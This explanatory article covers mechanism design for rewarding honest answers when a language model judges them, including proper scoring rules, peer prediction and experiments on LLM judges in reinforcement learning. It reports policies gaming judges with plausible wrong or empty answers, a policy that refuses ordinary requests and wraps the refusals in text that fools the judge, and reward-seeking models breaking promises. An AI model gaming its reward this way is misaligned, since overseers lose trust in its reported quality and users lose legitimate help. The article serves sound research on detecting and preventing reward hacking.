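# Incentive-compatible rewards when a manipulable model acts as the judge

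## What does it mean to pay for truth when a model is the judge?

Mechanism design is a branch of economics and game theory that looks for rules, usually about payment, under which people with private information do best by acting as the designer hopes. An auctioneer wants bidders to reveal what a painting is worth to them, and a survey firm wants respondents to answer honestly. Developers of language models now face a problem similar to the survey firm's. They train a model partly by rewarding it for good answers, and they often use another language model to decide which answers are good. The judging model makes mistakes, some of them predictable, and an answer can earn a high reward by exploiting them.

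Researchers have responded by borrowing methods that economists and computer scientists devised for human respondents. Peer prediction pays for a report according to how it relates statistically to other people's reports. In the Bayesian truth serum, each person gives an answer and forecasts everyone else's answers, and answers that turn out more common than forecast earn a reward. Both methods are meant to reward honesty when nobody can check the answer. Whether they still do so when a language model calculates the payment is a separate question.

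### The game

Take a journal editor who wants to know whether the argument in a paper is sound. The editor's dealings with the reviewers go roughly like this:

1. The editor puts the question to two or more participants, who may be people or models.
2. Each participant reads the paper and comes away with a signal, meaning whatever that participant privately knows or believes about the question.
3. Each participant submits a report, which may match the signal, leave parts of it out or contradict it.
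4. A judge processes the reports. A judge is any model whose output sets a payment or reward.
5. The editor pays each participant the amount that follows from the judge's output.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, describe nearly the same sequence for AI systems that summarise documents, review papers or translate text. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, had already defined the formal terms. A mechanism is a set of permitted reports and a function that calculates each person's payment from everyone's reports. A strategy is a rule, possibly with some randomness, for choosing a report based on a signal. Honesty is the strategy of reporting the signal unchanged. Other strategies include always answering "sound" and reporting the opposite of what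 one thinks. The editor sees only the reports, not the signals, and can influence the reports only through the payment function. In the classical theory that function is plain arithmetic, whereas using a language model in step 4 makes it much less predictable.

### Where models already judge

The clearest case is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one language model supplies the reward for training another. The model under training is the policy, and the model that supplies the reward is the reward model. The second term once suggested a network that learns from human preferences to output a single number, but it also covers a language model that a developer simply prompts to act as a judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives the standard objective for such training, which is to find the policy that maximises

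average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, reference model)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's rating. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from a fixed reference model, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The judge can rate one answer alone, compare two or rank a list, with or without a reference answer.

Such a judge produces a verdict, which is a direct rating of an answer as good, bad, right or wrong. Pairwise judges choose from a few possible verdicts. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) uses two, one for each answer, but the options can also include a tie or "unclear".

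Payments can also depend on a model's judgement. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international centre (AAA-ICDR, 2025) introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. According to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025), the tool evaluates the claims and drafts an award, and was trained using more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. A human arbitrator reviews the draft before it becomes final, so the model influences the award but does not decide it. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes relying more heavily on a language model, which would control payments for evidence. Traders who think the model has erred could stake money on a dispute. The proposal acknowledges that the judge remains a central point of failure.

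### Reward as payment

A reviewer is told about the fee beforehand and can plan around it, but reward can change a policy's behavior even if the policy has no information about the reward. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. If a stock phrase happens to raise the scores, training makes the phrase more common, even if nobody intended it.

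The economic reasoning still largely applies despite this difference, because it mostly concerns which behaviour earns most, and training favours behaviour that earns more, whatever the cause. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses payments from a peer prediction scheme directly as a training signal. It translates a guarantee that honesty pays into a guarantee that honest policies are locally optimal, meaning that small changes to such a policy would not raise its reward. Training may still fail to reach the honest optimum, or may settle at a different one. The drift penalty also gives the policy something to maximise besides the payment.

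Some models come closer to the reviewer who knows about the fee. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model and trained two copies of each on invented documents about what the grader rewards. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, the other that it rewards honesty. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. With a late snapshot, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%, so beliefs about what the grader rewards had come to affect behavior more as training went on. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so it is better evidence of what reinforcement learning can produce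 than of how released models behave. Still, a policy that acts on such beliefs could deliberately search for its judge's weaknesses instead of finding them by chance, as an ordinary policy does.

### Three strengths of incentive compatibility

A payment rule is incentive compatible if a participant does best by reporting honestly. The term covers guarantees of very different strength, because one participant's best choice may depend on what the others do.

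Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, the strongest form, means that honesty brings a participant the highest expected payment whatever the others report. Kong and Schoenebeck designed mechanisms that achieve this when participants answer many similar questions. Robertson and Koyejo also derive it for their payment rule, but only among strategies in which a participant transforms its own signal. Their result does not cover participants who coordinate through a shared source of randomness.

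A Bayesian Nash equilibrium requires only that honesty be best for each participant if everyone else is honest. Suppose the editor pays each of two reviewers $1 if their reports match. A reviewer who finds the paper sound thinks it 80% likely that the other did too, and a reviewer who finds a flaw thinks it 70% likely that the other also found one. If the other reviewer is honest, honesty earns 80 or 70 cents on average and lying earns 20 or 30, so honesty is an equilibrium. But it is not dominant, because if the other reviewer always writes "sound", a reviewer who finds a flaw earns nothing by reporting it and $1 by writing "sound". Two reviewers who always write "sound" are also in equilibrium, and they earn more than honest reviewers because their reports always match. Proving that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't show which equilibrium the participants will reach, so Kong and Schoenebeck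 also ask that the honest equilibrium pay more than the others, a property they call focal.

The weakest version is an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, in which no participant can gain more than a small amount ε on average by departing from honesty while the others stay honest. Results about language models tend to take this form because a model's probability estimates are never exact. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that honesty is an approximate equilibrium under its mechanisms if the language model predicts well enough. This guarantee is less reassuring when the participant is a training algorithm. A human reviewer may not bother to lie for a cent, but an algorithm that compares many thousands of answers can pick up quite small average differences in reward.

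### When the outcome comes to light

Honesty is easier to reward when the truth later becomes known, as it does with weather forecasts. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty by letting forecasters maximize their expected score when they report what they really believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected score of a forecast P when events follow the distribution Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q.

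The logarithmic rule, which goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, is strictly proper. It pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever then happened. Suppose a forecaster privately thinks that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. With natural logarithms, three possible announcements compare as follows:

| Announced chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score at a real belief of 70% |
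|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |

Announcing 90% brings a slightly better score on wet days and a much worse one on dry days, and the forecaster expects enough dry days for the exaggeration to lose. The same holds for any announcement other than 70%. (The scores are negative, but the organiser can add a fixed fee without changing which announcement is best.)

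Some payment rules reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose the organiser paid forecasters the probability they had given to the actual outcome, so that a 70% forecast of rain earned 0.70 on a wet day and 0.30 on a dry one. A forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 70% would earn 0.58 on average by saying so, but 0.70 by announcing that rain was certain. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this linear score is not proper, despite its intuitive appeal.

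Even a proper scoring rule relies on the forecaster caring only about the score. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes give the example of a climate scientist with ties to a construction company, who may overstate the risk of extreme weather so that the city builds flood barriers. They prove that when experts have such outside interests and the decision depends at all on their beliefs, no mechanism with a finite budget can guarantee the decision that their honest beliefs would have produced.

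### Verdicts and scoring models

A weather forecast can be checked the next day, but the editor may never find out whether the argument was sound, or may find out only after the reviewers are due to be paid. Economists call this problem elicitation without verification. It also arises with customer reviews, with surveys that ask people whether they have committed crimes, and in AI when a model answers questions that its overseers cannot check.

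Other people could rate the reports, but Lu and colleagues point out that someone would then have to motivate those raters. A language model could do this without a fee, but the editor would still lack a reason to trust its ratings.

A model can be useful here without rating anything. Robertson and Koyejo contrast asking a language model which of two texts is better, which produces a verdict, with asking it whether the two texts share information about the same source. A model that answers the second kind of question is a scoring model. It estimates how well one report predicts or matches another, without judging the quality of either. The mechanisms of Lu and colleagues work this way, paying more for a review the more it helps a language model predict another review. Qiu and colleagues call their judges "experts", which is a little misleading because these models only supply probabilities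 for one participant's answer, with and without another participant's answer as input.

To judge a proof well, a model has to be able to follow it. A scoring model has to capture how reports about proofs tend to correlate, which may be easier, so Qiu and colleagues hope that weak models can score much stronger ones. But a scoring model needs at least one other report with real information in it, and it cannot distinguish shared knowledge from a shared mistake. It is also still a language model reading text written by interested parties, who may be able to manipulate it.

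A judge that reads a reference answer and then marks a response out of ten is still giving a verdict, so the reference alone does not turn the judge into a scoring model.

### Manipulation

Manipulation is a change to a report that raises its score without adding information about the question. This definition follows *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes manipulation from degradation, the removal or corruption of relevant content. A good score should fall when someone deletes every other sentence of a review, but it should not rise when someone pads the review with filler, rewrites it in another style, or changes "a reasonable approach" to "a groundbreaking contribution".

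Under this definition, manipulation differs from lying. A restyled review can be entirely true and still count as manipulated if the new style alone raised its score, while a lie that lowers the score is dishonest but not manipulation. The definition also does not require intent, so it covers both a reviewer who deliberately games the judge and a policy that learned a score-raising phrase in training. When training reinforces such changes until reward rises without any improvement in quality, the result is reward hacking.

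Xu and colleagues test for manipulation by comparing average scores before and after each of six kinds of rewriting. A scoring method passes if they find no statistically significant rise. A pass is modest evidence of resistance, because it covers only the kinds of rewriting they tried and they could have missed a small rise. Their results do show that resistance to manipulation is a separate property from agreement with people. Of the methods they compared, language models that gave verdicts agreed best with human ratings, but manipulation still raised the scores they gave.

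## What happens when a model is trained on a judge's verdict?

A judge that marks answers right or wrong can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Both errors reduce the extra reward a model gets for honest work, and the reduction is simple to calculate.

### The price of effort

Suppose a participant earns a payment b whenever the judge accepts its answer. The judge accepts right answers at a rate TPR (the true-positive rate) and wrong answers at a rate FPR (the false-positive rate). Careful work costs the participant c and raises its chance of being right by D. Turning a wrong answer into a right one raises the chance of payment only by TPR − FPR, because the wrong answer would sometimes have passed anyway. Effort therefore pays only if

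b × D × (TPR − FPR) ≥ c

This is an illustration and leaves a good deal out, but economists reach the same form in more careful models. Jeong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, consider someone who hires an operator for a control system, cannot observe the operator's effort and may not impose fines. Leaving aside delay and aversion to risk, the bonus they derive is the cost of effort divided by the difference that effort makes to the chance of passing a test. Liu and Chen (2016), in *Learning to Incentivize*, study crowd workers who earn a bonus for giving the same yes-or-no answer as a randomly chosen co-worker. If diligent workers are right with probability P_H and lazy ones with probability P_L, the smallest bonus that makes everyone work in equilibrium is

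highest cost of effort / ((2P_H − 1) × (P_H − P_L))

Here P_H − P_L is D. The other factor is TPR − FPR when the co-worker is the judge, because a diligent co-worker matches a right answer with probability P_H (the TPR) and a wrong one with probability 1 − P_H (the FPR).

Suppose careful work costs $1 and raises the chance of being right by 0.4. With a perfect judge, a payment of $2.50 is enough to cover that cost on average. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a judge's TPR − FPR fell from 0.313 to 0.059 while a model trained on its verdicts. That drop would raise the necessary payment from about $8 to about $42.

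Raising the payment b is a poor remedy because it also raises the return on making wrong answers look better. In Zhou's experiment, the judge came to accept wrong answers about 25 percentage points more often. An increase of that size is worth about $2 per wrong answer when the payment is $8, and nearly $11 when it is $42.

The remedy cannot work with some training algorithms. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more likely. Doubling every reward has no effect because the standard deviation doubles too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that under GRPO the expected advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is (TPR − FPR)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the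 rewards. In the paper's model, wrong answers disappear if TPR − FPR is positive and take over if it is negative. At zero, the policy does not move systematically toward either right or wrong answers. Training runs on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards showed the same change of direction at zero.

This is fairly reassuring because it implies that a judge only slightly better than chance slows learning without reversing it. Other experiments are consistent with this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), random errors did modest harm. The best average score on unit tests fell from 0.892 when both error rates were 5% to 0.869 when both were 30%, though most settings had a single run. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) covers errors that arise naturally when a test suite is too lenient. Training did not make wrong programs more common in any of three model families,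 although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

Unlike random errors, a language model judge's errors depend on the text it evaluates, so they can change as the policy changes. Rad and colleagues note that both acceptance rates may drift during training.

### Self-play on school mathematics

Zhou's experiment shows how far the rates can drift. It used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with numerical answers. It mainly used Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, as both policy and judge. In each round the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, then scored them for correctness without seeing a reference answer. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same problem and trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. The main runs had two rounds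 and were repeated with three random seeds.

Zhou also compared each final answer with the correct number. The judge never saw this exact-match check, and training didn't use its results. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge approved rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed near 0.20. At the end, nearly four in five of the answers the judge approved were wrong.

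This setup left little room for accuracy to improve under any reward. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the policy's extended reasoning and asking for only a final answer and a short trace. In a control run with the same data and algorithm, Zhou rewarded exact matches with the correct number, and accuracy rose by only 0.03. Rewarding the judge's verdict raised the pass rate by 0.14 while accuracy stayed flat, whereas rewarding exact matches changed the gap between pass rate and accuracy by less than 0.01.

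Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, the judge might have become more lenient during training. To test this, Zhou froze the original judge and gave it wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model, acceptance rose from 44% to 93%. Since the judge was fixed, these increases came from changes in the answers. The wrong answers that passed were shorter than before and neatly structured, with errors in the arithmetic.

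Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the new wrong answers. The last column below applies the effort inequality to Zhou's figures:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | TPR − FPR, before and after | Payment needed afterwards, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65%, 91% | 0.313, 0.059 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta | 48%, 57% | 0.270, 0.082 | 3.3 |
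| Gemma-3-12B, from Google | 76%, 92% | 0.207, 0.051 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57%, 77% | 0.377, 0.165 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44%, 55% | 0.311, 0.086 | 3.6 |

These figures come from the mildest of the three seeds. Averaged over all three, the unanimous panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

Training does not always find such answers. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Training is also not necessary to find them. On programming problems, Zhou had a model write 16 candidate programs and picked one that the judge accepted. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true rate by 0.20 for a single candidate and by 0.59 for the program picked from 16. The picked programs passed the hidden tests about as often as single candidates,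 29% of the time against 27%.

### How large the gap can become

The gap between a judge's pass rate and the truth has a simple formula. Let EM be the share of answers that exactly match the correct one, and let FNR be the share of right answers that the judge rejects, which is 1 − TPR. The judge's pass rate is then

EM × (1 − FNR) + (1 − EM) × FPR

Subtracting EM leaves

gap = (1 − EM) × FPR − EM × FNR

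Before training, Zhou's policy had an exact-match score of 0.209, and the judge had a false positive rate of 0.651 and a false negative rate of 0.036. The formula gives 0.515 − 0.008, or about 0.51, which matches the gap Zhou observed. The judge was badly wrong from the start, and training widened the gap to 0.735.

FPR cannot exceed 1 and the subtracted term cannot be negative, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − EM. This bound only restates that a judge cannot pass more than 100% of answers, so Zhou's description of it as falsifiable seems too strong. The interesting result is how close training brought the gap to the bound, which was 0.791 for this policy. When Zhou let the policy reason at length, its accuracy was 0.84, the bound was 0.164 and the gap after training was 0.086.

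The gap was smaller because there were fewer wrong answers. The judge still accepted 54% of them. If pass rate and accuracy agree on easy problems, a developer therefore still has little reason to trust the same judge on hard ones.

### Which errors a policy finds

TPR − FPR stayed positive throughout Zhou's main experiment, which the model of Rad and colleagues would suggest is enough for wrong answers to die out, but they persisted. The short training and the different algorithm may partly explain this. Another likely reason is that an average acceptance rate hides differences among wrong answers. If a judge accepts one kind of wrong answer as readily as a right one, training does not discourage that kind and may replace other wrong answers with it. If the judge's errors were random, there would be no such kind for the policy to learn.

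In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked which of a judge's weaknesses a policy exploits first. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model against seven judges, and tracked 14 kinds of empty or nearly empty response that such judges sometimes mark correct. They defined the exposure of each kind as the rate at which the policy produced it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the kind with the highest exposure spread first. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted which kind would spread first in only six of those runs.

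A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with the base model it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the base model in one. The fine-tuned judge happened to accept more of the empty responses that the policy was already producing.

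All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. GRPO rewards an answer relative to the others in its group, and on a hard problem an empty response that passes may be the only one of eight to receive any reward. It then gets about 2.6 times the boost it would get on an easy problem.

Only 19 of roughly 175,000 responses from the original policy were of the kinds in question, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy to produce them. Without this fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. A weakness in the judge can apparently stay harmless until a policy begins to produce the responses that trigger it. A test on a fixed set of manipulated answers cannot predict whether that will happen, because it measures only what the judge accepts.

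### Why more judges do not solve the problem

An obvious safeguard is to ask several judges and reward an answer only if all of them accept it. In Zhou's experiment, this lowered the acceptance of wrong answers after training from 91% to 55%, barely better than the 57% accepted by the strictest judge alone. If the three judges had erred independently, the panel would have accepted about 47% of wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918).

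Zhou's explanation is that the judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Zhou assumes that each judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer never falls as the answer becomes more plausible, and that the panel combines verdicts by a monotone rule, meaning that one more acceptance can never turn a pass into a fail. Majority voting, unanimity and any weighted vote with a cut-off and no negative weights are all monotone. Zhou proves that, under these assumptions, the panel's chance of accepting a wrong answer also never falls as plausibility increases. A policy that learns to write more plausible errors therefore cannot lower its pass rate and will usually raise it. Requiring unanimity makes the panel less likely to accept a wrong answer, but that chance still usually rises with plausibility, and it approaches certainty wherever every judge is nearly certain to accept.

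The proof assumes that plausibility is the only signal the judges share and that their remaining errors are independent. Further shared errors would make a unanimous panel worse. The proof does not cover a judge that runs a program or otherwise checks something unrelated to plausibility.

Zhou also trained a policy directly on the unanimous verdict of the three judges. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%, and true accuracy did not change.

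Judges' errors overlap even when nobody optimises against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula from survey statistics converts their average error correlation φ into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more such judges cannot raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and the best single judge on 71.8%, whereas Kohli's simulation of independent judges reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such case would be expected if they were independent. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy shortfall, even when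 Kohli used the correct answers to tune the weights.

Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because Kohli defines the right answer as the majority view of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss elsewhere, with ten judges providing only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones. Choosing judges from different families or varying the prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

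### Making the judge answer first

Zhou tried two repairs, and the second worked. The first told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the candidate answer if in doubt, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers in an audit of 128 problems. The second required the judge to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and counted the candidate as correct only if the two matched. Acceptance of wrong answers fell to 1.2% in the same audit. The judge could see the candidate answer both times, so the improvement did not come from hiding it.

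The judge could apparently do the mathematics, since it solved about 93% of the problems when it worked alone. But seeing an answer first biased its calculations towards agreeing with that answer.

The repair comes with a guarantee. A judge that reaches its answer independently can accept a wrong candidate only by arriving at the same wrong answer. It must then have made a mistake of its own, so

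FPR ≤ 1 − solve accuracy

where solve accuracy is the judge's success rate on the problems that the policy got wrong. Here the bound is about 0.07. The observed 0.012 is lower still, presumably because two solvers who both go wrong often reach different numbers. The first attempt's 0.719 is ten times the bound, which suggests that the judge was not really solving the problems independently.

In a stricter version, the judge never sees the candidate, and a program compares the two answers. TPR − FPR was 0.96 for this version on the full test set, which lowers the payment in the earlier illustration from $42 to about $2.60. When Zhou used it as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The new reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed essentially flat.

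Having the judge commit to its own answer first works only if the judge can solve the task. On the programming problems with 16 candidates, it reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The matching rule also limits the reward a policy can get, because a right answer passes only if the judge gets the problem right too. A policy that becomes better than its judge gets no reward on the problems only it can solve, which are where a developer most needs help.

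There are narrower limits as well. The final answer must be something a program can match, such as a number, which excludes essays and most advice. Zhou suppressed the policy's reasoning in the main runs, so the largest improvements come from a policy that was wrong four times in five. The result also assumes that policy and judge make largely unrelated mistakes, an assumption that optimisation can undermine. (Zhou did not test debate, in which a second model tries to expose errors in the answer.)

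*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) shows how solutions selected partly on a judge's verdict can score well and still be wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks in 12 rounds of eight, and the two best solutions seeded the next round. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the solutions that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests. On one task, merging overlapping intervals, there were 90 such solutions out of 96 in the first run and 93 in the second. When the judge had to commit to its own solution before grading, there were none.

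On another task, parsing durations, the repair increased the number of wrong but high-scoring solutions from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution wrongly accepted malformed inputs, and the search rewarded programs that did the same. In one run, the programs ended with an official score of 0.99 but scored 0.667 on the hidden tests, exactly the same as the judge's own solution. The other two tasks were too easy to show any difference.

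Gozel also asked the judges to solve the tasks directly. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so the complete success there may be partly due to a lucky draw of the committed solution. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, solved it in all three. When Haiku served as the judge, even without the repair, only 4 of the 96 solutions scored at least 0.8 while failing the hidden tests. The experiments covered four tasks with at most two runs of each arrangement, which is too few to estimate how often the repair fails. The results suggest testing a judge on the task itself before relying on it, whatever its general reputation. Gozel found that none of 24 relevant judge configurations in eight popular evaluation toolkits used the repair by default, so few developers are likely to be using it that way. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and declares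 this as a competing interest.

### Answers that cannot be matched

Many requests to language models have no single correct answer, so developers often score responses against a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies this way on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they counted how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

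With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Requiring the panel to be unanimous makes the count conservative, though its members may make the same mistakes. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, which supports the finding.

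Using a stronger judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. When models compared answers without the rubric, they preferred those of the original, untrained policy to those of the policy trained with the stronger judge. The trained policy's answers were more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate and less concise.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether judges do better if they reason before giving a score. They used one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. It scored other models' answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on roughly 164,000 of these scores. Some judges learned to output a score directly, while others first learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies on the small judges' scores for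 up to 1,200 steps, and the gold-standard model rated the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard to a similar degree on a fixed set of answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the two main reasoning judges scored 85.9 and 89.3. They behaved very differently in training. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually earned close to the maximum reward from that judge while its gold-standard score fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Penalizing the policy for drifting from the original model did not prevent it, nor did giving the judge rubrics written by the gold-standard model.

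Policies trained with the reasoning judges also scored better and better with the gold standard, improving sharply after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers of a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it refused ordinary requests and surrounded each refusal with text that led the judge to consider the refusal correct. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected followed this pattern.

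The judges' training helps to explain the result. Reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning, without copying the gold standard's reasoning, led to the same falling gold-standard scores as the non-reasoning judges. Imitation apparently made the small judges similar enough to the large gold-standard model that a policy trained on their verdicts could learn the large model's weaknesses, so a high gold-standard score was no longer evidence of quality. Zhou's exact-match check could not fail this way because it did not depend on any model's verdict.

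The answers also received inflated scores from a judge that had no part in the experiment. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers. On its creative-writing section, the Llama policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time, which placed it above the far more capable Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder general prompts, but a version trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs reached 86%, almost level with OpenAI's o3. The policies built on Qwen models scored lower, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to warn it about this specific pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

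## How do peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum pay for honesty without checking it?

Zhou's exact-match check could separate right answers from wrong ones because someone already knew the numbers. When nobody does, an organiser can pay two participants based on how their reports about the same thing compare. This requires no judge, but the comparison has to favour honest reports, and the most obvious comparison often fails to do that.

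### Paying for agreement

Output agreement pays a fixed sum when two reports match. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 payment schemes and traces output agreement to a computer game that von Ahn and Dabbish built in 2004. Two players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same label. The game banned certain words and paired players at random to hinder collusion. It was a cheap way to label images for artificial intelligence.

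The weakness of matching is that it rewards a good guess at what most people will say, so expert knowledge tends to go unreported. Suppose the picture shows an Iberian lynx and one player recognises it. That player is still better off typing "lynx", because the partner probably can't tell one lynx from another.

A numerical example shows when this happens. An item is good or bad with equal chance, and each participant who examines it sees either "high" or "low". A participant sees "high" with probability 0.8 if the item is good and 0.3 if it is bad. Once the item's quality is fixed, the signals are independent. A participant who saw "high" therefore believes the item is good with probability 0.4/0.55, or 0.727, and expects a peer to have seen "high" with probability

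0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 = 0.664

For a participant who saw "low", the same calculation gives 0.411. Matching happens to work here because this participant thinks a peer probably saw "low" too (0.589).

Now suppose that 90% of items are good. A participant who sees "low" still thinks the item is probably good, and puts the probability that a peer saw "high" at 0.66. At $1 per match, reporting "low" earns 34 cents on average and "high" earns 66 cents. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement discourages the complaint, which is probably among the most useful reports the site could get.

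### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues solved this by treating each report as a forecast of somebody else's report. Their peer-prediction method has three steps:

1. A participant reports a signal, "high" or "low".
2. The organiser works out what a person with that signal should expect a chosen peer to report. In the example with equal chances, a report of "high" becomes a forecast that the peer will say "high" with probability 0.664, and a report of "low" becomes a forecast of 0.411.
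3. The organiser pays the participant by applying a proper scoring rule to that forecast and the peer's actual report.

The participant never has to state a probability. Any strictly proper rule will do, including the logarithmic one. The quadratic rule pays

2q(outcome) − sum of q²

where q is the forecast and q(outcome) is the probability it gave to what the peer reported. If both participants report "high", the first earns 2 × 0.664 − (0.664² + 0.336²), which is 0.774. The full set of payments is:

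| Participant's report | Peer reports "high" | Peer reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.774 | 0.119 |
| "Low" | 0.306 | 0.662 |

If the peer is honest, a participant who saw "high" expects 0.554 from reporting it and 0.426 from lying, and one who saw "low" expects 0.516 from reporting it and 0.388 from lying.

When the peer is honest, the participant's signal implies a definite belief about what the peer will report. An honest report leads the organiser to submit that belief as the forecast, while a false one leads the organiser to submit a forecast that the participant thinks is wrong. A strictly proper scoring rule pays most, in expectation, for the forecast the participant believes, so any lie lowers the expected payment. Honesty is therefore a strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

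This also fixes the case where 90% of items are good. A report of "low" is then treated as a forecast that the peer will say "high" with probability 0.66, compared with 0.78 for a report of "high". Someone who saw "low" expects to earn 0.551 by reporting it and 0.522 by lying. An honest "low" earns more when the peer says "high" (0.769) than when the peer agrees (0.129), because the report lowers the forecast probability of "high" but still treats it as the more likely answer.

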